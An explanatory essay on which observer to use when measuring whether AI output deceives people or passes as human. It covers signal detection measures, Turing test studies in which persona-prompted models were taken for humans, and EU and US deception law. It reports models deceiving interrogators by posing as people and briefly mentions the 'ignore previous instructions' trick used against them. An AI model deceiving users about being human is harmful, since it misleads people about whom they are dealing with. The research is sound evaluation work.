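# Choosing the observer in tests of whether AI output deceives people or passes as human

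## How an observer's judgement is measured

Researchers use two main kinds of test to measure how far AI output can mislead people. In a test of authorship, a judge sees material from both people and machines and says which is which. The best-known example is the Turing test, which the mathematician Alan Turing proposed in 1950. In its usual form, an interrogator converses in writing with a person and a machine, and the machine passes if the interrogator cannot reliably pick out the person. In a test of deception, a judge sees true and false claims and says which to believe. The result of either kind of test depends on the judge as well as the AI system, sometimes heavily, though reports tend to treat it as a property of the system.

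*Inverse Turing Bench* (Hager, Rathi and colleagues, 2026) uses 557 pairs of written conversations from a Turing test. In each pair, an interrogator talked with a human in one conversation and an AI system in the other, and the judge's task was to say which was which. The interrogators, who could ask whatever they liked, were right in 54.6% of the pairs, where chance would give 50%. Among automated judges that read the same transcripts, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was right in 75.9%, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 in 77.9%, and GPTZero, a commercial detector of AI text, in 89.4%. The AI systems came close to passing when the interrogators judged them but plainly failed when GPTZero did. A claim that some output "passes" is therefore incomplete unless it names a reference observer, the real or hypothetical judge against whom the tester sets the threshold.

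There are four main candidates for the observer. The ordinary user belongs to the population that will meet the output and has no special training in detecting AI. The most easily deceived users are the members of that population least able to see through the output. The expert examiner is a judge whom the tester has selected or trained for skill at the task, and who has time and a reason to look. The ideal observer is a hypothetical judge who makes the statistically best use of all the information in the output.

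Comparing all four requires a common measure. The two obvious ones, the fooling rate (the share of AI outputs that a judge takes for human) and the share of correct answers, both mix a judge's ability to tell AI text from human text with the judge's tendency to favour one answer. A judge may miss AI text because they can't tell it from human text, or because they are reluctant to label anything as AI. Signal detection theory, which grew out of statistical decision theory in the 1950s, measures the ability and the tendency separately.

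### Evidence, a cut-off and two kinds of error

Landy's *Signal Detection Theory* starts with the example of a person on a foggy street at night, trying to tell whether someone is coming. The sound of footsteps, a faint outline and a trace of perfume combine in the brain into a single number, the strength of the evidence that someone is there. A person judging whether AI wrote a text does something similar, combining its vocabulary, rhythm and typos into an impression of how AI-like it is. If the judge has any ability, AI texts get higher numbers on average. The numbers still vary a good deal within each kind, because some people write blandly, some AI texts are rough, and the judge's attention wanders. On a graph, the numbers for human and AI texts form two overlapping humps.

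No rule classifies every text in the overlap correctly, so the judge picks a cut-off and calls every text above it "AI". The hit rate, H, is the share of AI texts above the cut-off, and the false-alarm rate, F, is the share of human texts above it. The fooling rate is 1 − H. When the judge assesses claims instead of texts, calling a false claim false is a hit, and calling a true claim false is a false alarm.

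Lowering the cut-off raises both the hit rate (H) and the false-alarm rate (F), so a suspicious judge catches more machines but also mistakes more people for machines. Stanislaw and Todorov point out in *Calculation of signal detection theory measures* (1999) that the hit rate can rise while the false-alarm rate falls only if the two humps overlap less. The share of correct answers also depends on the cut-off, as well as on the mix of texts in the test. In *Represented but misread* (2026), a study of language models as judges, one set of chats held 239 AI texts and 61 human ones, so a judge who always answered "AI" would have scored about 80%.

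Signal detection theory instead measures distances along the evidence scale, in standard deviations. In its simplest form, it assumes that both humps are normal (bell-shaped) and equally wide. Two functions convert between shares and distances. The function Φ gives the share of a standard bell curve that lies to the left of a position, so Φ(0) = 0.5 and Φ(−1.64) = 0.05. Its inverse, z, gives the position for a share, so z(0.05) = −1.64.

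Suppose 4% of human texts land above the cut-off. Since z(0.04) = −1.75, the cut-off must sit 1.75 standard deviations above the average human text. The hit rate locates the cut-off relative to the average AI text in the same way, and subtracting leaves the distance between the two averages. That distance is the judge's sensitivity:

d′ = z(H) − z(F)

A d′ of 0 means that the humps coincide and the judge is guessing. The response bias, or criterion, is the distance of the cut-off from the point midway between the two averages:

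c = −½[z(H) + z(F)]

Because of the minus sign, a judge with a positive c needs a lot of evidence before saying "AI" and so leans towards "human" (or, when judging claims, towards "true").

Suppose Judge A calls 38% of AI texts and 38% of human texts "AI", while Judge B calls 38% of AI texts but only 4% of human texts "AI". Both take 62% of the AI texts for human, so the fooling rate alone can't distinguish them. For Judge A, z(0.38) = −0.305 appears on both sides of the subtraction, so d′ = 0, and c ≈ 0.31. Judge A can't tell which texts are which and leans mildly towards "human". For Judge B, d′ = −0.305 + 1.751 ≈ 1.45 and c = ½(0.305 + 1.751) ≈ 1.03. Judge B separates the texts rather well but is very reluctant to call one "AI". If B moved the cut-off down to the midpoint, the fooling rate would fall from 62% to about 24% with no gain in skill, but B would also call about 24% of human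 texts "AI". If A became more suspicious, each extra AI text caught would bring, on average, one more false accusation, given equal numbers of AI and human texts.

Published values of c can be compared directly only if they are measured from the same point. Landy measures c from the mean of the no-signal distribution, which here would be the distribution for human texts. In his worked example, an observer scores 47 hits in 60 signal trials and 21 false alarms in 60 no-signal trials, which gives a c of 0.385. Measured from the midpoint between the two distributions, c for the same answers is about −0.20, and the negative sign indicates a lean towards "yes".

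### The two judges in real data

Yan, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Socially fluent AI decouples conversational signals from source identity in online interaction*, found that people performed very much like Judge A. They put 786 people into online teams of three, some of which included undisclosed AI agents, and afterwards asked each person whether each teammate was human or AI. Participants called 31.7% of the AI teammates "AI", but they also called 27.6% of the humans "AI", so the first figure alone overstates how well they could detect AI. Sensitivity was 0.12, with a confidence interval that includes zero.

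Yan and colleagues call the participants' lean towards "human" slight, based on β, the height of the signal hump at the cut-off divided by the height of the other hump. When the humps nearly coincide, that ratio is close to 1 wherever the cut-off sits, so β barely reflects a lean. The same rates give c ≈ 0.54, which indicates a more than slight lean.

The study also let participants answer "not sure", which they did for 16% of their judgements. The hit rate of 31.7% counts "not sure" as a failure to say "AI", which implies a fooling rate of 68%. The fooling rate is 52% if it counts only the AI teammates that participants called human, and 62% if the "not sure" answers are excluded. Excluding them leaves sensitivity at about 0.12 but lowers c from 0.54 to 0.37. A fooling rate from a test with a "not sure" option is therefore hard to interpret unless the study states how it counted those answers.

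One reader in *People who frequently use ChatGPT for writing tasks* (Russell, Karpinska and Iyyer, 2025) resembles Judge B. In that study, five people with long experience of using language models for writing judged batches of 30 human and 30 AI articles. When the AI articles came from OpenAI's GPT-4o, this reader, whom the paper calls Annotator 3, identified 26 of the 30 and mislabelled 2 human articles as AI. When they came from o1-pro, a newer OpenAI model, Annotator 3 identified only 5 of the 30, a fooling rate of 83%, and mislabelled no human articles.

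That zero makes d′ infinite, because z(0) is minus infinity. The most common remedy raises rates of exactly 0 slightly, lowers rates of exactly 1 slightly, and leaves other rates unchanged. Another, the log-linear correction, adjusts all the data whether or not a zero occurs. It adds 0.5 to the counts of hits and false alarms, and 1 to the total each count is divided by. With this correction, Annotator 3's hit and false-alarm rates on o1-pro become 5.5/31 and 0.5/31, which give d′ ≈ 1.22 and c ≈ 1.53.

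| Judge | Hit rate | False-alarm rate | Fooling rate | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judge A | 38% | 38% | 62% | 0 | 0.31 |
| Judge B | 38% | 4% | 62% | 1.45 | 1.03 |
| Participants in Yan and colleagues | 32% | 28% | 68% | 0.12 | 0.54 |
| Annotator 3 on o1-pro, in Russell and colleagues | 17% | 0% | 83% | 1.22 | 1.53 |

By fooling rate the untrained teammates did better than Annotator 3, and by sensitivity they did far worse. (They judged quite different material, so the comparison is only of what the two measures do.)

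Annotator 3's high c is weak evidence of a sudden increase in caution. On GPT-4o, the same calculation gives c ≈ 0.17 and d′ ≈ 2.46. A little under half of the rise in c occurs because the AI texts are less AI-like, which moves the midpoint between the two distributions towards the human texts and leaves an unchanged cut-off further above it. The rest depends on the difference between two false alarms and none, which could easily be due to chance in batches of 30.

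Small samples are a general weakness of these measures. Hautus (1995), in *Corrections for extreme proportions and their biasing effects*, simulated thousands of experiments with known sensitivities to compare the log-linear correction with a more common one. The log-linear correction always underestimated sensitivity, so the direction of its error was predictable. The more common correction could err in either direction and usually erred by more. With 100 trials, it gave an average estimate of 0.56 for a judge who had a true d′ of 1 and answered "signal" on 95% of noise trials.

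No correction can make d′ reliable when it is calculated from only a handful of trials. Yan and colleagues also computed a d′ for each participant, found that the values clustered around zero, and concluded that the average was not masking a minority of good detectors. But each participant made just two judgements. Someone with one AI and one human teammate can only score −1.35, 0 or 1.35 after the log-linear correction, whatever their real ability. The pooled result rules out a large group of skilled judges, but there could well be a small one.

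### Putting the two texts side by side

A tester can measure a judge's performance across all cut-offs instead of computing d′ from one. As the cut-off moves from strict to lax, H and F both rise from 0 to 1, and plotting H against F gives the receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve. Guessing produces a curve along the diagonal, while a good judge's curve bows towards the corner where H is 1 and F is 0. The area under the curve (AUC) therefore ranges from 0.5 for guessing to 1 for perfect judgement. The tester can get several points on the curve from one person by asking for confidence ratings and treating each step of the scale as a different cut-off.

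The AUC also has a concrete meaning. Pick one AI text and one human text at random, and the AUC is the probability that the judge finds the AI text the more AI-like of the two. To see why, take an AI text with some evidence value x. The chance that a random human text falls below x is 1 minus the false-alarm rate for a cut-off at x, and averaging that chance over all the AI texts adds up precisely the area under the curve. So the AUC is also the score to expect in a forced-choice test, which shows one AI and one human output together and asks which is which. With normal humps of equal width there is a formula for it. The judge goes by the difference between two evidence values, and such a difference has a spread √2 times as large as that of a single value, so

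AUC = share correct in forced choice = Φ(d′/√2)

Judge A would get 50% and Judge B about 85%. *Represented but misread* uses the formula in reverse to calculate d′ from the AUC, as √2 · z(AUC).

Forced choice removes most of the bias towards "human" or "AI" because the judge has no cut-off to set. Even a judge who suspects everything or nothing must pick one of the two. Forced choice is also easier than yes/no judgement, so scores from the two tasks are not directly comparable. In the *Inverse Turing Bench*, GPTZero scored 89.4% on pairs but 77.4% when it classified the same conversations one at a time. A judge with a neutral cut-off who scores 77.4% on single items has a d′ of about 1.5, for which the formula predicts 86% on pairs. The change of task would therefore explain roughly two-thirds of the gap. The rest may arise because GPTZero's normal cut-off is off-centre or because its scores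 do not follow bell curves.

Forced choice still allows one bias, a preference for one position. Zhao, Pansardi and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond pass or fail*, showed judges pairs of short answers, one by a person and one by a GPT model, one after the other. In this design, c measures the preference for the first or the second answer. Human judges had no systematic preference. GPT-4, when asked to find the AI answer, strongly preferred the first, with c = −0.715. A preference that strong would lower Judge B's accuracy from 85% to an average of 79%, with 96% correct when the AI text came first and 62% when it came second. Showing each order equally often prevents such a preference from being mistaken for skill, but it does not restore the lost accuracy.

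The wording of the question also affects forced-choice results. When judges see one AI answer and one human answer, "Which is the AI?" and "Which is the human?" are logically equivalent, because identifying one identifies the other. Yet in a study by Zhao and colleagues, human judges shown answers written by GPT-5 reached a d′ of 0.77 when they had to find the AI and only 0.27 when they had to find the human.

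Scores below chance also need care. Hager and colleagues' conversations come from a study in which interrogators picked GPT-4.5 as the human 73% of the time when it was told to play a particular character, according to UC San Diego's *AI Can Seem More Human Than Real Humans*. They were therefore right 27% of the time, which gives a d′ of about −0.87. Stanislaw and Todorov attribute negative values to sampling error or to judges who mix up the two responses, but neither seems a good explanation here. These interrogators told the two kinds of witness apart fairly consistently but took the AI for the human. Averaging can hide this completely. The human score of 54.6% on the *Inverse Turing Bench* looks close to guessing, but it combines 68.5% on conversations where the AI had no such character and 39.9% on those where it had one.

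### Where the measures can mislead

d′ is independent of the judge's lean only if both humps are normal and equally wide. Stanislaw and Todorov regard equal width as the more doubtful assumption, and it may fail for authorship because a few AI models may well write more uniformly than thousands of different people do. Suppose the AI hump is half as wide as the human one and its average is one human standard deviation higher. A judge whose cut-off sits at the average human text gets H = 98% and F = 50%, which gives d′ = 2. If the cut-off moves up to the average AI text, the rates become 50% and 16%, and d′ = 1. The judge has the same evidence in both cases, but the measured sensitivity halves because the judge is more reluctant to call a text AI. The AUC is about 0.81 in both cases.

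A single pair of hit and false-alarm rates cannot show whether the two humps are equally wide, because two equally wide humps will fit any such pair. Confidence ratings can, because they give a pair of rates for each of several cut-offs. If the humps are normal, plotting z(H) against z(F) for these cut-offs gives a straight line. Its slope is the width of the human hump divided by the width of the AI hump, so equal widths give a slope of 1. Many studies already have the data. Russell and colleagues collected a confidence score from 1 to 5 with every verdict, which makes a ten-step scale from "surely human" to "surely AI", though they report only hit and false-alarm rates. *Represented but misread* includes a different check, varying the order of the answer options and the share of AI texts stated in the prompt. Both changes should move the cut-off without affecting sensitivity.

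Pooling the answers of different judges also distorts the measure. Suppose a second judge is as skilled as Judge B but leans equally far the other way, calling 96% of AI texts and 62% of human texts "AI". Each judge has a d′ of 1.45. Pooling their answers gives rates of 67% and 33%, and so a d′ of 0.88, which is too low for either judge. Ramos (2026), in *Is it Cake or is it AI?*, reviewed 30 studies of whether people can recognise AI-made content, with accuracy ranging from 28% (20 language instructors judging translations) to 100% (two expert poets). Most of the studies gave only a pooled proportion of correct answers, without results for individual judges. Stanislaw and Todorov would allow pooling only among judges of similar ability and similar lean, a condition that a sample of ordinary users is unlikely to meet.

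## The case for the ordinary user

Deceiving someone means causing them to believe something false, so whether an output deceives depends on the people who encounter it. Supporters of the ordinary user conclude that those people should set the standard. A bot deceives its users only if some of them take it for a person. If nearly all of them do, it has deceived them, even if a specialist with enough time would have recognized it as a bot.

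Jones and Bergen (2026) take much the same view of the test in *Large language models pass a standard three-party Turing test*. They describe it as a direct measure of a model's ability to make people falsely believe that it is a real person, and as a measure of substitutability, meaning whether a system can take a person's place without the other party noticing. The harms that concern them, such as misinformation and social engineering (manipulating people into giving up money or secrets), occur when a machine fools the people it talks to, whether or not it would fool a panel of examiners.

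### Turing's average interrogator

Turing chose an ordinary judge too, though he wanted to know whether machines can think, not whether they deceive. In *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* (1950), he predicted that in about fifty years computers would play his imitation game so well that an average interrogator would have at most a 70% chance of telling the machine from the human after five minutes of questioning. The 70% was a forecast, though people have since used it as a pass mark. Turing's actual standard compared two versions of the game. In the first, a man and a woman answer typed questions, and the man tries to make the interrogator take him for the woman. In the second, a machine takes the man's place, and Turing asked whether the interrogator would go wrong as often as before.

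The forecast sets a fixed level of accuracy for the interrogator, and the comparison does not. When the interrogator faces both witnesses, 70% correct corresponds to a d′ of √2 · z(0.70) ≈ 0.74, so a machine could meet the forecast against an interrogator with real but modest skill. The comparison allows for poor interrogators, because an inattentive one will also make more mistakes about the man and the woman. But if interrogators are so inattentive that they guess in both games, every machine passes.

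In *Can Automatic Calculating Machines Be Said To Think?* (1952), a BBC radio discussion, Turing replaced the lone interrogator with a jury "who should not be expert about machines". The jury repeatedly questions one witness at a time, and the witness is sometimes a real man. The machine passes if it fools a considerable proportion of the jurors. This is a yes/no test instead of a forced choice, and because some witnesses are human, the tester can measure a false-alarm rate as well as a fooling rate. The jurors can ask anything and the machine can use "all sorts of tricks", according to IEEE Spectrum's *What Turing Himself Said About the Imitation Game*. Under those rules, Turing thought a machine would need at least 100 years to stand a chance.

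Turing's reason for excluding experts fits his own question better than the question of deception. Wheeler (2020), in *Deceptive Appearances*, traces the rule to Turing's view that people stop regarding a process as thought once they can follow how it works. In the broadcast, Turing said that they then see it as "unimaginative donkey work". An AI specialist might therefore refuse to call any machine intelligent, however it behaved. But that prejudice would matter little if the specialist only had to say which of two witnesses was the machine. Using ordinary judges in tests of deception therefore needs a different justification, and the philosopher Diane Proudfoot's reading of Turing comes close to providing one.

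### The observer's reaction as part of the property

Proudfoot (2022) argues in *An Analysis of Turing's Criterion for 'Thinking'* that Turing treated intelligence as a response-dependent concept. Many philosophers think colour is such a concept. On their account, something is red if it looks red to people with normal sight in normal light, and nobody can say what red is without mentioning those people. In Wheeler's general form, x has the property F if and only if observers of kind O judge it to have F in conditions C. Proudfoot's version for Turing is that a computer thinks if, in the actual world, it appears intelligent to an average interrogator in an imitation game on any topic. She leaves out "only if" because Turing allowed that a machine might think and still fail his test.

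Proudfoot's evidence in *A New Interpretation of the Turing Test* includes a 1948 report by Turing, which she quotes at length. Turing wrote that whether we regard something as intelligent depends as much on "our own state of mind and training" as on the thing itself. Two people could judge the same object differently because one of them had worked out the rules of its behaviour. He then described an early imitation game, played at chess, in which the judge and the human opponent were both to be "rather poor chess players", so the judge's limited skill was part of the design from the start.

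The general form is useless until someone fills in O and C. Wheeler points out that describing the observers as whoever tends to get the answer right makes the formula true but empty. Similarly, in an evaluation of AI, "It would fool any reasonable judge" means very little until the tester has said which judges count as reasonable.

Some critics object that a criterion of this kind is subjective and so has no scientific value. Proudfoot replies that a judgement can depend on human reactions and still be free of personal bias, which is why the definition refers to normal observers in set conditions and not to any one person. The definition also doesn't rely on a poll of opinions, which Turing dismissed as an absurd way to settle whether machines think. Similarly, asking people whether a chatbot could fool them doesn't show whether it does.

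Wheeler's more serious objection is that if being intelligent just means appearing intelligent to an average interrogator, then an expert who disagrees is wrong "simply because she disagrees with the domain-novice". Wheeler prefers to treat the interrogator's reaction as a provisional pointer to some underlying property, much as people identified water by its look and taste before anyone knew it was H₂O. Later discoveries about how the machine works could then overturn the interrogator's verdict.

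This seems a good objection to a theory of intelligence, but it is much weaker against a standard for deception. When an expert identifies a chatbot and a novice takes it for a person, they disagree about who wrote the messages, and the expert is right. That doesn't make anyone wrong about whether the chatbot deceived the novice. Response-dependence arguably fits deception better than it fits thinking, the concept for which Proudfoot proposed it.

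Choosing an observer is harder for "passing as human", because the phrase can mean that people take the output for human work or that nothing in the output reveals its origin. Ordinary users' reactions settle whether people take it for human work, but they are only evidence, and often poor evidence, of whether anything in it reveals its origin.

### Five minutes with GPT-4.5

Jones and Bergen ran the largest recent test with ordinary judges in Turing's three-party form. Their study, which first appeared as a preprint in 2025, supplied the conversations for the *Inverse Turing Bench*. They recruited 126 psychology undergraduates at UC San Diego and 158 people through Prolific, a platform that pays research participants. Each person played eight rounds, four as the interrogator and four as the human witness. The interrogator chatted with a human and an AI system at once on a split screen for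 up to five minutes, then said which was the human. Both witnesses tried to persuade the interrogator that they were the human. The analysis covers 1,023 games, which had a median of only eight messages.

The main models tested were OpenAI's GPT-4.5 and Meta's LLaMa-3.1-405B, each with two prompts. The plain prompt told the model to convince the interrogator that it was human and supplied some background, such as recent news. The persona prompt also told it to act as an introverted young person who knows internet culture and uses slang. Jones and Bergen picked this persona and these models after trying five prompts and seven models, so the results show how well a carefully selected model and prompt can impersonate a person, rather than how a typical chatbot comes across. For comparison, they included ELIZA, a rule-based chatbot from the 1960s, and GPT-4o with the plain prompt.

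The win rate reported for each system is the share of games in which the interrogator picked it as the human. The interrogators' accuracy against that system is 100% minus its win rate.

| AI witness | All games | Students | Prolific workers |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 with persona | 73% | 69% | 76% |
| LLaMa-3.1 with persona | 56% | 45% | 65% |
| LLaMa-3.1, plain prompt | 38% | 26% | 47% |
| GPT-4.5, plain prompt | 36% | 28% | 42% |
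| ELIZA | 23% | 18% | 27% |
| GPT-4o, plain prompt | 21% | 17% | 25% |

Jones and Bergen count a system as passing if interrogators do not identify the human significantly more often than chance. By that rule, both models passed with the persona. Jones and Bergen acknowledge that any machine would also pass if bored participants clicked at random. But interrogators correctly identified the human in 77% of games against ELIZA, so most of them must have been paying attention. GPT-4.5 with the persona also had a statistically significant lead over the human witnesses in both populations.

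The rule is also lenient when there are few games. LLaMa's 45% against the students came from 108 games, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from roughly 36% to 55%, and the students may well have had some ability to spot it.

The interrogators mostly chatted as people do when they meet a stranger online, making small talk in 61% of games and asking about feelings, opinions or experiences in half. Only 12% of games included questions that tested knowledge or reasoning, the sort Turing imagined. The most accurate interrogators typed something bizarre or tried a standard trick for derailing a language model, such as telling it to ignore its previous instructions, but few people did either. Anyone who wants to know whether a machine can be told from a person will see this as bad interrogation, but supporters of the ordinary user count it as part of the finding, because people who meet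 these systems outside the laboratory are likely to chat in the same way.

Because five minutes is short, Jones and Bergen ran a further test with 15-minute games. In it, 205 Prolific participants played 396 games, with a median of 44 messages per game across the two chats. GPT-5 replaced GPT-4.5, which OpenAI had withdrawn, and used the same persona. GPT-5 won 59% of its games, LLaMa 56% and ELIZA 17%. GPT-5's lead over the human witnesses was barely statistically significant and LLaMa's was not significant, but neither model came close to failing.

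### One mistake in 37 games

Temtsin, Kaber and colleagues (2026), including Proudfoot, reached the opposite result in *A Rigorous Turing Test*, also with non-expert judges. They tried to follow Turing's instructions as closely as possible. They recruited people from the University of Canterbury in New Zealand and, because Turing had ruled out experts, kept anyone from computer science or philosophy out of the computer version of the game. Interrogators sat in a separate room from the human witness, chatted with both witnesses on two laptops, and took as long as they wanted. Each person played only once.

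Interrogators correctly identified the model, OpenAI's GPT-4-Turbo, in 36 of the 37 games. The team also ran 37 games in which a man pretended to be a woman, and interrogators were right in only 16 of them. The machine failed badly by Turing's comparison, since it fooled interrogators in 3% of games and the men fooled them in 57%. The men's success rate was statistically indistinguishable from 50%, so in this case Turing's comparison set much the same standard as Jones and Bergen's rule.

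Temtsin and colleagues conclude that it is premature to claim that language models have passed the test, and suggest short time limits may explain the earlier successes. But the two studies differ in nearly everything except the broad type of judge.

| | Jones and Bergen | Temtsin and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Model | GPT-4.5 and LLaMa-3.1, later GPT-5 | GPT-4-Turbo |
| Character | Introverted young person who uses slang | Canterbury student who writes formally but makes errors |
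| Time | 5 minutes, later 15 | No limit, about 14 minutes on average |
| Interrogators | Psychology students and Prolific workers, online | University members, in person |
| AI taken for the human | 73% and 56%, later 59% for GPT-5 | 3% |

Time probably explains little. The average Canterbury game lasted 14 minutes and the median 12, and GPT-5 won most of its 15-minute games. LLaMa provides a cleaner comparison because Jones and Bergen tested it at both lengths, with the same persona and on the same platform. Its win rate fell from 65% to 56%, a drop small enough to be due to chance. Temtsin and colleagues also report that interrogators who finished within five minutes were all correct. There were only four such games, and people may have decided quickly because the machine was easy to spot, but they give no sign that more time made the difference.

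The choice of model and prompt can account for far more. In Jones and Bergen's study, replacing the persona with the plain prompt cut GPT-4.5's win rate from 73% to 36%. The study's closest match to the Canterbury machine is GPT-4o with the plain prompt, which won 17% of its games against students. Canterbury's GPT-4-Turbo, which OpenAI released in late 2023, is an older model from the same family. If the comparison starts from GPT-4o's 17%, the gap to explain is 14 percentage points instead of about 70, and longer games and chance in a small sample could explain a good part of it.

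The Canterbury prompt may have further reduced GPT-4-Turbo's chances of passing as human. It called for formal language, replies of no more than two sentences and few questions in return, and Jones and Bergen's interrogators most often cited linguistic style as the reason for their verdicts. The prompt also had the model claim to study at the interrogators' university but gave it no facts about the place, so a question about Tuesday's lectures could have been enough to expose it. Jones and Bergen, by contrast, gave their models the current psychology course schedule.

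The choice of interrogators is the least promising explanation. Excluding computing students should, if anything, have helped the machine, although Jones and Bergen found no link between knowledge of language models and accuracy. The Canterbury result is good evidence that GPT-4-Turbo, with that prompt, does not pass, but it gives little reason to doubt the results for GPT-4.5 and GPT-5. Temtsin and colleagues suggest that it may extend to other language models, which is hard to reconcile with GPT-5's 59%. To settle whether time matters, someone would need to give a recent model the slang-using persona and let the interrogators talk for as long as they like.

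### Which ordinary users?

The case for the ordinary user has held up fairly well so far, because most of the disagreement between the two studies seems to concern the machines. But Jones and Bergen's own results weaken it, because they depend on which population is judging. LLaMa with the persona won 45% of its games against students and 65% against Prolific workers, a gap too large to put down to chance. Both models with the plain prompt pass with Prolific workers and fail with students, whether the pass mark is Jones and Bergen's or the 70% from Turing's forecast.

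It is not clear why the students did better. They asked more logic and maths questions, while Prolific workers asked more about emotions and taboo subjects. But the students were also more accurate when both groups used the same strategies, with one exception. Jones and Bergen suggest that common ground helped, since a student can ask another student about campus lunch spots or the latest slang. If so, the students' advantage depended on the human witnesses as well as on what the students knew, because each group questioned witnesses from its own population. A student questioning a 40-year-old Prolific worker might have lost that advantage.

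A supporter of the ordinary user can accept that rates of deception vary between populations and propose testing the people who will actually encounter the output. That is reasonable, but it gives up the idea of a single ordinary user whose verdict settles whether a model passes. It also leaves open whether to base the threshold on the average member of the chosen population or on someone easier to fool, a choice consumer law has also had to make.

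Jones and Bergen found that no trait they measured, including age, knowledge of language models and how often people used chatbots, consistently predicted accuracy. They infer that the ability to spot AI is spread fairly evenly. This inference is weak because each interrogator in the five-minute study played only four games, each against a very different opponent, which is far too few to show whether the same people are fooled repeatedly.

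A test can draw its observers from the right population and still put them in an unrealistic situation. Interrogators in a Turing test know that one of the two witnesses is a machine, while most people chatting online have no such warning. Proudfoot notes that judges in the early Loebner Prize contests, an annual competition for chatbots, were extremely suspicious and would rather mistake a human for a machine than face the embarrassment of the opposite error. The online team members whom Yan and colleagues studied leaned towards "human". Passing a Turing test is therefore stronger evidence about everyday deception than failing one, because a model that fools people who are looking for a machine will probably fool those who aren't. GPT-4-Turbo succeeded in only one of 37 games, but it is still quite possible that many unsuspecting users would take it for a person.

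### Thresholds that drift

Ordinary users also learn. Jones and Bergen argue that the test measures how well a witness fits the interrogator's idea of what humans are like, or fails to fit their idea of AI, rather than measuring humanlikeness directly, and that those ideas can change quickly. Some interrogators chose ELIZA as the human because it seemed sarcastic or rude, which they did not expect of an AI. That would have been an odd reason before people grew used to polite assistants. ELIZA's rules are decades old, but it did about as well as GPT-4o with the plain prompt, partly because interrogators' expectations had changed.

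A fixed threshold, such as a rule that no customer-service bot may win more than 30% of its games, is awkward to use when users' ability to spot bots changes. The same bot might break the rule one year and satisfy it a few years later because its users had learned what to look for. The reverse could also happen if people learned to watch for habits that newer models no longer have. Evaluators could therefore conclude nothing certain about the models from a change in the win rate.

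The natural reply is that the drift in results reflects a real change in deception. If users learn to recognise a model, it deceives fewer of them, and the measure should reflect that. On this view, drift is a reason to date every result and repeat the test on a schedule. Temtsin and colleagues also call for regular retesting, because the models keep changing, and a single schedule could track changes in both the models and their users.

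A change in win rate between tests could come from the machines or the people. To tell which, the tester needs to include at least one old system, unchanged, in every round. Jones and Bergen could do this with LLaMa, whose weights Meta has published, and with ELIZA, but not with GPT-4.5 once OpenAI had withdrawn it. Among Prolific participants, LLaMa and ELIZA both did worse in the later test, falling from 65% to 56% and from 27% to 17% respectively. If nothing else had changed, this would have been a first hint that people were getting better at spotting machines. But the games were also three times as long, and only another round of five-minute games could have separated the two explanations.

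## The average person and the most easily deceived person in law

Long before chatbots, regulators had to decide whether a sales claim is deceptive if it misleads a desperate patient but not a doctor, or a child but not an adult. Laws on AI disclosure raise the same question of whose mistakes count, and lawmakers have not settled on one answer. The European Union's AI Act uses three different observers in a single article.

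### Three observers in Article 50

Article 50 of the AI Act has applied since 2 August 2026. It requires companies to tell people when they are dealing with an AI system or looking at certain kinds of AI-made content, with fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. The European Commission explains how it interprets these duties in its *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems*, dated 20 July 2026. The guidelines are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively.

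A chatbot's provider, the company that puts it on the market under its own name, must design it so that people learn they are dealing with AI, unless this is obvious to someone "reasonably well-informed, observant and circumspect". The Commission bases this person on the "average consumer" of EU consumer law. It says the provider should first identify the chatbot's audience, which includes everyone likely to come across it as well as its intended users, and then consider how well-informed, observant and circumspect an average member of that audience is. The presence of children, elderly people or people with disabilities lowers the average, and restricting the chatbot to professionals raises it.

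The provider must then show that this average member would have "almost no doubt" that they were dealing with a machine. Knowing that chatbots exist is not enough, because people may still fail to recognise one. The Commission accepts that users would obviously be dealing with a machine in the case of a coding assistant available only to professional developers, or a computer-controlled character in a single-player game. It does not accept this for a robotic pet that closely resembles a real animal, or for a helpdesk chatbot whose replies users may take for a person's.

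In the cases that qualify, the setting gives the machine away, and its language could be perfectly human. A Turing test can't measure this kind of obviousness, because it deliberately removes any setting that would identify the machine. (Researchers can still run such tests without telling participants which witness is the AI, since the Act exempts systems that serve only scientific research.)

Under the average-person test, a provider can't rely on the exception at all if the general public can use its chatbot and the chatbot's artificial nature is less obvious to children, elderly people or others who may struggle to recognise it. This gives vulnerable users much more weight than lowering the average to account for them would. This approach may be open to challenge, because the exception itself mentions only the reasonably well-informed person.

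The Commission also wants a chatbot to disclose that it is an AI whenever a user asks, or when the conversation suggests that the user is confused about this. The observer in these cases is the actual person in the conversation rather than a hypothetical one.

The Commission rejects the average person as the observer for deep fakes. The Act defines a deep fake as AI-made or AI-altered images, audio or video that imitate real people, objects, places or events and that would "falsely appear to a person to be authentic or truthful". An organisation that uses AI to make a deep fake must label it, whether or not it meant to deceive anyone. When it applies the definition, it has to consider the different kinds of people likely to see the content. If they include children, elderly people or people who know little about AI, the content may count as a deep fake even if it would falsely appear authentic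 or truthful only to them.

A company need only consider the audience it could reasonably foresee. If it shows a video only in its staff newsletter, it does not have to ask how the general public would react or plan for people passing the video on beyond that audience.

A third duty is to mark AI output, and here the observer is software. Providers of systems that generate images, audio, video or text must give the output a machine-readable mark, such as a watermark, and make a means of detecting it available. The detector has to distinguish the provider's output from other content under normal conditions and after common alterations and deliberate attacks. These requirements concern sensitivity, but the guidelines set no minimum hit rate or maximum false-alarm rate. Systems on the market before August had until 2 December 2026 to comply.

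An image that fools everyone who sees it can satisfy the marking duty, as long as the detector finds the mark and gives a result that people can read. A deep fake must also have a label that people can notice without any tool. A video may therefore need both a watermark that software can detect and a visible label that its most easily deceived viewers can notice.

### Reasonable people in American law

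American consumer law once tended to protect the easily deceived. According to the textbook chapter *Unfair Trade Practices and the Federal Trade Commission*, an appeals court said the public that the law protects includes "the ignorant, the unthinking, and the credulous". At that time, a statement needed only a "capacity to deceive" to break the law.

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces the law, narrowed this standard in a policy statement (1983), over the dissent of two commissioners. Under the statement, a practice is deceptive if it is likely to mislead consumers who act reasonably in the circumstances, on a point likely to affect their choices. Critics objected that this would make deception harder to prove.

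The FTC considers it deceptive to mislead "a significant minority of reasonable consumers", so a reasonable consumer need not be a typical one. It does not say how large the minority has to be. The FTC also presumes that an interpretation is reasonable if the seller intended to convey it. A company that instructs its chatbot to pose as a person would therefore probably find it hard to argue that consumers were unreasonable to believe the chatbot.

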